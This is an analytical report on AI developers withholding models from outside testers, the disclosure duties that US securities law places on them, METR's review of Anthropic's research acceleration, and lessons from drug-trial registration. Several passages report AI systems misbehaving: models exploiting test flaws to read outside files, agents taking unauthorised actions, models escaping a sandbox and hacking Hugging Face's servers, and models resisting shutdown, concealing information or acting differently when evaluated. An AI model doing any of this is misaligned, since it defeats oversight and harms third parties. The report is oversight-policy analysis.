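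Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK institute, although comparable American organisations had it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have it either. ENISA had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

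The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That seems too broad, because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute early access. The Mythos 5.1 case was the first for an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

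The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who heads Parliament's business and trade committee. Byrne had complained on 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that the institute took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, though he didn't mention Mythos. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", ITPro reported. He also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as saying the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

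The institute can probably learn roughly how capable the best models have become by testing Astra, but it can learn much less about how Mythos 5.1 behaves. Anthropic's model report describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, which nobody could have learned by testing an OpenAI model. Anthropic did let some outsiders test Mythos 5.1, since the report also mentions that an external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

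The institute could still test Fable 5.1, which is open to anyone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two are the same model with different safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that Fable has extra classifiers, or filters that screen for dangerous uses. A tester with an ordinary Fable account could study the model's honesty or try to break its safeguards. Measuring the underlying model's ability to help with a cyberattack would be much harder, since the safeguards exist to block such requests. According to ITPro, the earlier Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for high-risk requests, so a tester who asked it to plan an attack might have been measuring Opus instead.

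### The White House request

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

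Neither company confirmed the request. The reports describe the White House's request but not what the companies did, so it is also uncertain whether the institute received the three September models.

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express noted that the announcement didn't name all the models. Google, which makes Argon, was not one of the companies the White House had reportedly asked to wait. When reporters asked about access more generally, Narayan said he was very confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models". That sounds more like an expectation than confirmation that the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

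| Model | Launched or announced in 2026 | UK institute's access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April | Before release | Minister's statement; the institute's own published tests |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | By June | Before release | Minister's statement |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | None before launch | Director's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | Before release | Director's letter |
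| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Unknown | Reported White House request |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Unknown | Reported White House request |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | By 12 October | Minister's statement |

### Who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic could have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of export restrictions, because the US government asked it to, or for reasons of its own.

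The June export restrictions can't have legally kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK, because the US lifted them two months before Anthropic launched the model. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after officials discovered a way around the models' safeguards. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations receive Mythos 5 without an export licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions altogether within three weeks of imposing them. By September, an EU agency was testing Mythos 5.

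They may still have made Anthropic cautious. The company had taken its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks, and ITPro reported that Anthropic offered the US government expanded early access to help end the dispute. After that, the company had good reason to check with the government before sending a new model abroad.

There is more evidence for a government request. In June the same White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI then released the model to a short list of approved partners. The June order is voluntary, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes Gold Eagle, a programme that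 implements it, as closer to a gating mechanism.

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, reports that some British officials already suspected the US government had asked the company to withhold the model but couldn't confirm it. The American official who later spoke to Politico said reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

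That statement is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra before release at almost the same time. Either OpenAI ignored the policy, or American testers had already finished testing Astra. The second explanation seems more likely, since the policy as the official described it only requires the US to go first. Google's experience is also consistent with that explanation. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Google was taking part in the US government's pre-release process when it announced Argon, and the UK institute was testing Argon within twelve days.

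Anthropic might also have wanted to avoid more critical findings from the institute while preparing to sell shares to the public. In August the institute's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its lab. But OpenAI received the same criticism and still submitted Astra. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that, in the same week as the Mythos news, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. That would be odd for a company mainly trying to avoid scrutiny.

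Anthropic has not explained its decision. It probably withheld Mythos 5.1 to stay in step with the US government, but it is less clear whether officials had asked it to do so by 1 September or the company guessed what they wanted.

### Obeying a government's request

While the June export restrictions were in force, Anthropic couldn't lawfully give Mythos 5 to a foreign tester without permission. It could refuse a request, though at some political and commercial risk. If Anthropic followed a request in September, it still submitted selectively, but not necessarily to hide a bad result.

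The reason a model is withheld should affect what the institute infers about it. If the US government asks every developer to wait, safe and dangerous models will both be missing, so unravelling fails and the institute learns almost nothing about Mythos 5.1 from its absence. A developer with something to hide could then cite the government's request as its reason for withholding a model.

The model may also have received less outside testing overall. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the UK institute has more capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American testers alone may not be able to make up for the lost testing. The loss may not be temporary. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the decision "just the start of what is to come", because he thinks the US government increasingly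 treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would help in some cases, but perhaps not in this one. If it applied to models released in the UK, it might cover Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer to anyone there. It would also conflict with any future American export ban, and a developer unable to comply with both might stop selling the model in the UK.

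### Models that developers haven't released

Outsiders often learn that an unreleased model exists only because its developer announces something it did, or because something goes wrong.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. It is unclear whether any outside body had tested the model, though CAISI may have, since it had tested other unreleased models by May.

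OpenAI probably had no legal duty to submit the model, because it had published the model's work without giving anyone access to the model itself. At most, it had to give California a confidential summary of any in-house risk assessment.

The manuscripts would be a good reason for a tester to ask for access. Although proving theorems isn't dangerous in itself, a model unusually good at long chains of reasoning may also be unusually good at finding flaws in software.

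Unreleased models can also do harm outside the company developing them. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. An oversight scheme that starts at release would have come too late for the unreleased model. But the escape happened during a test, so giving more outsiders access to such models also has risks.

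Whether a model counts as released can also be debatable. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it deploys the model publicly, and sets a 30-day limit for some internal uses. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that Anthropic probably broke this rule with the original Mythos. The company published its discussion on 7 April, the day it announced the model, but had already given a small set of outside customers access through a research programme. The post argues that this could count as public deployment. It is less certain that Anthropic missed the 30-day limit. Anthropic could reasonably disagree that it had deployed the model publicly, since a few selected customers are hardly the public in the ordinary sense, but the dispute shows that compliance can depend heavily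 on how a company interprets its own rule.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

The best-known complaints of 2025 were about safety reports that developers published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. It published a report in April, but on 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released a letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise and setting "a dangerous precedent".

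*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, in TIME, found that Google DeepMind hadn't given the UK institute the model before release. The company replied that it had shared the model with the institute, and both accounts can be true if the institute received it after the launch. A reader who saw only Google's reply could easily have assumed that the institute had the model before release.

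OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a model report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July, also without a report. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI published no results until August.

All three companies have since become somewhat more open to outside testing. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to the UK institute before release, and xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, including for chemical and biological risks.

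### Why nobody can count the cases

These cases are good evidence that developers sometimes withhold models from testers, and that their reasons include government pressure and their own judgement that a model doesn't need a report. The cases can't show how often this happens, partly because testers, like developers, don't publish full lists of the models tested.

In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the UK institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave a similar answer in March to a question about xAI's Grok (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026).

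The government has nevertheless announced access when it had it. Ministers or officials mentioned Mythos and Fable in June, Astra in September and Argon in October. The public learned that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1 from people in government who spoke to a newspaper. Official statements therefore probably make the institute's access look better than it is. Press coverage has the opposite bias, because newspapers are more likely to report a refusal than a routine submission.

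The institute could correct both biases by publishing a list of every model it requested and whether it received each one before launch, even if the list came out a year late.

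## What investors are told

A developer that sells shares in the United States has a stronger legal duty to disclose information to investors than to government testers. Anthropic could lawfully withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, but buyers can sue if the company omits certain facts from the documents it uses to sell shares. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share sales ever while METR was studying its internal data, which makes it possible to compare what METR, the public and investors each received.

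### When leaving something out is unlawful

US securities law is concerned with material facts. The Supreme Court held in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts follow Basic v. Levinson (1988) and weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter.

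The same dangerous test result can matter a great deal to a small company's investors but very little to a large company's. Suppose a failed safety test means a 5% chance that a developer will have to withdraw a product worth $20 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, which is 10% of the value of a $10 billion company but only 0.1% of the value of a $1 trillion one. Anthropic would be worth roughly $1 trillion at the top of its price range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Courts don't apply this as a formula, and a company that sells itself on safety might have to treat the failure as material even if the expected loss is a small share of its value.

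A company can be liable for misleading investors even if the evidence it left out was thin. In Matrixx v. Siracusano (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports of users losing their sense of smell. The Supreme Court rejected its argument that the reports could be material only if there were enough of them to be statistically significant.

A company doesn't always have to disclose a fact to investors, even a material one. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, has a general anti-fraud rule called Rule 10b-5. One part of it prohibits false statements and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what the speaker left out. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court had to decide whether that part also prohibits silence. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and it hadn't told investors about a coming international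 limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Its share price fell by about 41% in 2018 after it announced that customers were renting less storage. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, alleging that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat to its business.

The justices ruled unanimously that investors can't sue under this part of the rule over pure silence. In their example, a child who ate a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents is purely silent, while one who says he "had dessert" has told a half-truth. The SEC can still take action against a company that ignores its disclosure rules.

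The duty is stricter for a registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. A US company selling shares to the public for the first time usually files a Form S-1, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement omits a material fact that the rules require it to include, even if nothing in it is misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

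Those rules require a company to describe its main risks and any known uncertainties reasonably likely to affect its finances. They don't require a list of its AI models or safety tests. A developer could therefore file a complete registration statement and still have models its investors have never heard of.

### Three made-up disclosures

Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on the model that earns most of its revenue. The model passes nine and fails the tenth, which checks whether it evades the software that monitors it. Managers know they may have to withdraw the model, so the failure is material.

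If a publicly traded company says nothing about its tests, investors probably can't sue under the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue in Macquarie. The SEC might still act if a test failure belonged in the company's annual report as a known uncertainty. Silence in a registration statement is much riskier for the company because buyers can sue over the omission itself.

If the company instead reports the nine passes, it has probably told a half-truth. Each result is accurate, but many readers will assume that the model didn't fail anything important. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. If the half-truth were in a registration statement, the company could be liable even for an honest oversight.

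The hardest case is a company that says only that its testing was "comprehensive". Courts often dismiss such vague praise as salesmanship that no reasonable investor relies on. The word might also be accurate, since a model can be tested for everything and fail. The claim becomes riskier if the company adds that the results support a safe launch, or if it didn't test for an obvious danger such as cyberattacks. A company that left out such a danger could be liable even if the model passed every test it took.

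Outside a share sale, then, a listed company faces more legal risk if it publishes the evaluations its models passed than if it publishes nothing. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to say less about safety, which would leave regulators and the public worse informed.

### Cases about overstated AI

The best-known US cases about AI claims concern companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

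| Case | What the authorities found or alleged | False statement or omission |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, March 2024) | An investment adviser claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, which it didn't; it paid $225,000 | False statement |
| Global Predictions (SEC, March 2024) | An investment adviser falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser; it paid $175,000 | False statement |
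| Presto Automation (SEC, January 2025) | A restaurant technology company claimed that its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, and didn't disclose that another company had supplied its early speech recognition | Both |
| Nate (prosecutors and the SEC, April 2025) | The founder allegedly raised over $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases in a shopping app, when workers overseas did most of them by hand | Alleged false statements, with alleged concealment of the true automation rate |

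Presto's case comes closest to selective submission, because leaving out the supplier changed the meaning of what the company had said about its product. The SEC didn't fine Presto, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances. The Delphia and Global Predictions cases rested on the law for investment advisers and concerned claims made to clients, so they are little guide to what an AI developer must put in a prospectus.

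The SEC appears to have brought no case over a company's withholding of an AI safety test. This is weak evidence that companies rarely withhold such tests, because a withheld test is much harder to discover than a false claim about a product.

Investors bring cases too. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that counts securities class actions, recorded 15 about AI in 2024, up from seven in 2023. In June 2025, Apple shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI to its Siri assistant. That complaint was again about overstated progress, whereas the main criticism of Anthropic, unusually, was that it had understated its progress.

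### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. If models improve very quickly, a company could have a dangerous model before its safety work catches up. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the acceleration or only expects it. Over three months, different readers received different accounts of how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

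| Date in 2026 | Readers | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public | A risk report stating that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR | A private version of that report, test scores for unreleased models, other internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| 26 October | Investors | A prospectus warning that AI-assisted research might outpace safety work |
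| 5 November | Public | METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, without most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| 10 November | Investors | An amended prospectus stating that Anthropic had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models |

The two versions of the August report differ on this point. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

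The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

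METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates the rate of progress on well-specified tasks. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the published measurements, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

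These figures don't directly contradict Anthropic's August sentence, because Anthropic was estimating how much AI assistance had sped up its research, while METR's headline figure includes every cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone has multiplied it by about 1.8. On that rough calculation, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been true in October. The private version's wording therefore supports METR's criticism of the August report better than the headline figure does.

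The estimate also depends heavily on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that much harder to believe. An investor who judged Anthropic's speed by its products would have been using an unrepresentative sample.

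### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR disclosed both and wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

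Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about.

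The safety argument is reasonable for training methods, and it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. Anthropic's earlier dealings with METR offer some support for the argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether the company's models might act against its wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic and three other developers, likewise found that the companies had withheld little important information beyond the omissions it noted. The heavy redactions came when METR studied what makes research faster. That pattern fits a company guarding its methods better than one hiding bad news generally, although the October review was lighter and relied on a single document.

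The argument doesn't explain the August wording nearly as well. Anthropic could have admitted that the acceleration might already exceed two without revealing anything about how to achieve it. Anthropic also let METR publish its overall estimate in November, so by then it evidently didn't consider the number itself too dangerous to share.

Anthropic has held back safety findings at least one other time. It asked one of its Claude models to review part of the August report and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude objected that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment when it could have given a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

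Anthropic withheld a few items even from METR as too sensitive. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The dropped check may be the most serious gap for anyone assessing the company's safety promises, because METR at least saw the redacted evidence and could take it into account. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

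### What the prospectus says about models and tests

Anthropic's S-1 has 97 pages of risk factors. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* compares this with 37 for SpaceX, by one published count. According to the filing, some models tried to resist shutdown, concealed information, or behaved differently in tests when they seemed to recognise that they were being evaluated. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the filing's warning that the company might discover some of a model's abilities only after customers start using it.

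These admissions are frank, and the one about recognising tests is especially useful because it gives investors a reason to discount good results. But published accounts of the prospectus don't mention an inventory of unreleased models or of the tests that Anthropic ran. Investors could learn more about Model 2 from the August risk report, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes. The public learned about Models 3 and 4 through METR.

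Anthropic warns in its risk factors that the growing use of AI in research "may cause" models to advance faster than the company can develop safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Companies can be sued for saying that something "may" happen when it already has. Facebook once warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when the firm Cambridge Analytica already had. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place the next year. Anthropic's position looks stronger because it presented its use of AI to speed up research as a fact and treated only the consequence for safety as uncertain, and METR didn't find that safety work had already fallen behind.

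In its amendment of 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view of METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought from reading the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but easier to reconcile with METR's formal review, which called an earlier crossing only plausible.

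In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion. Anthropic's sentence might well be misleading in this way if the company's internal data had clearly shown that current models met the threshold, but the published evidence doesn't show that. Anthropic also can't rely on the legal protection that listed companies have for forecasts, because Congress excluded initial public offerings from it.

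Investors would also have to show that the distinction mattered to them, and their interests here differ from the public's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan. Faster progress than Anthropic admitted may therefore be good news to a shareholder, though it may alarm a safety regulator. The regulator can't sue under Section 11 and has to rely on the same concerns affecting the share price.

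Securities law has no general exemption for facts that would be dangerous to publish, so Anthropic couldn't use its safety argument to keep a material fact out of the prospectus. But it could disclose the fact without the evidence, for example by telling investors that research is speeding up but not which training methods are responsible.

### Missing numbers and missing tests

Gaps in Anthropic's financial information were much easier to spot. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compared the public filing with the company's confidential drafts and found that a table of contractual obligations had been empty since the first draft in June. The October filing also left third-quarter revenue blank. Anthropic filled in most of the gaps on 2 November, including contractual obligations of $895.4 billion.

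Everyone could see these blanks because the table showed where numbers were missing. There was also a deadline, because the June accounts would generally have become too old to use on 13 November. No equivalent table lists safety tests, and no rule makes an old test result expire when a company trains a better model.

Other companies' filings suggest that warnings about AI are now routine. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Most of these companies use AI but don't develop frontier models, and counting warnings doesn't show what the companies knew when they wrote them.

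Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for its own share sale. If the sale goes ahead, OpenAI will have to publish its registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before presenting the offer to investors. Readers will then be able to compare the drafts and see which warnings OpenAI added or softened, but they won't see a test that it left out of every draft.

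## What drug trials, vehicle approval and nuclear inspection show

Anthropic's investors have no list of safety tests to check its prospectus against. In a few older industries, outsiders have such a list or something close to it. Researchers could count the antidepressant trials missing from medical journals because a US regulator had its own record of them. European authorities can take a car that is already on sale and compare it with the one the maker sent for testing. Nuclear inspectors in South Africa used a closed plant's logbooks to check how much weapons-grade uranium it had made.

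### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. The plan for each trial must specify in advance what the company will measure and how it will analyse the data. The company must then report the results according to that plan and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. Doctors learn about drugs mainly from journals, where the company has much more choice about what to publish.

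In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles they could find on those trials. When they found no article, they asked the manufacturer whether it had published the results, sending a certified letter as a last resort.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
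|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither positive nor clearly negative (12) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

The articles also made the drugs look more effective than they were. The drugs' advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the FDA's data.

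Missing trials explain only part of this inflation. Using the FDA's figures for the published trials alone, Turner and colleagues found an advantage of 0.37. So leaving out whole trials added roughly 0.06, and the way the articles presented the remaining trials added another 0.04. Eleven articles presented a different, positive result as the main one after the planned main outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of them didn't mention the planned outcome. A list of all the trials would have revealed the 23 missing ones, but finding the problem in these 11 articles required comparing each with the original plan.

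Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit their negative trials to journals or the journals had rejected them. The FDA had the results of all 74 trials, so selective publication misled doctors and patients rather than the regulator. Selective reporting by AI developers can mislead both regulators and the public, because governments often have no fuller record than the public does.

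A follow-up suggests that publication has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative ones, seven appeared as negative, six didn't appear, and the company behind the other two combined them in a single article with a positive headline result. The share of negative trials that were reported openly rose from 11% to 47%. (The counts in the 2008 paper give 8% for the older drugs, but the difference hardly matters.)

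The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, or from 32% to about 21% of the true effect, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. But only six trials were unpublished. Five of them tested the same drug, vilazodone, and none tested the two newest drugs, so one company's habits could account for much of the remaining inflation.

The comparison was possible because the FDA receives the plan before the trial starts, and the company can't sell the drug without the FDA's approval. AI developers don't have to file their test plans in advance or get a licence before they launch a frontier model.

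Drug trials are also hard to hide because they take months and involve hundreds of patients and the doctors who treat them. An AI developer can run many tests in an afternoon on its own computers, with no outside witnesses. Even if it had to register its tests, it could try each one privately first and register only those it expected to pass.

### A public list of trials

The FDA never designed its record for doctors, so the US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose by 73% in five months. Researchers registered because they wanted to publish, not because the law had changed. This suggests that an organisation with something developers want, such as a large customer or a popular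 leaderboard, could secure many registrations without legislation.

A 2007 law then made registration compulsory for many trials and required their sponsors, the organisations responsible for them, to post results. Results are generally due one year after the last measurement of the main outcome. Gottfried (2026) explains in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* that sponsors must post tables covering the participants, the main and secondary outcomes, and any harmful effects. The duty doesn't cover phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mostly test whether a drug is safe enough to continue. Detailed rules settling which trials the law covered didn't come into force until 2017.

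Once the list was public, outsiders could count the missing results by computer. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the entire register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and either on time or late for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 with no posted results.

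Allowing for other differences between the trials, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for drug and device companies as for universities and hospitals. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. The sponsors with the most money at stake reported most often, so unreported results are poor evidence that a sponsor wanted to hide bad news. Experience seems to matter a great deal, because sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few.

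Under this law, sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so even a trial that looks overdue only because the sponsor entered the wrong date puts the sponsor in breach. But for commercial reasons, the register doesn't disclose whether certain trials belong to an application for a new product. DeVito and colleagues had to leave a trial out of their count when the legal duty depended on that fact. Outsiders have a bigger version of this problem with AI, because developers don't have to publish the training totals that determine whether the state laws apply.

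Compliance still seems to be patchy. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The 2019 figure was 36%, but the two analyses chose their trials differently, so the drop may not be a real improvement. Sponsors who do report are often late, even for approved drugs. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit.

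Weak enforcement is a likely reason. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it starts with a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily, according to the agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement. The FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and eight formal notices since 2021, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

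TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* notes that, by April 2026, the FDA had never collected a fine for missing results. It also describes two cases in which a formal notice was enough. Acceleron Pharma posted results for an abandoned cancer drug after the FDA threatened it with penalties in 2021, and Ocugen met a 30-day deadline to post results for an eye drug that had missed its main goals. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the FDA could obtain many more results just by sending more notices.

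The agency doesn't publish a running count of compliance either. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford University publishes one on its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, and was still updating the data in November 2026. An AI regulator with a small staff could get similar free help if it published its list.

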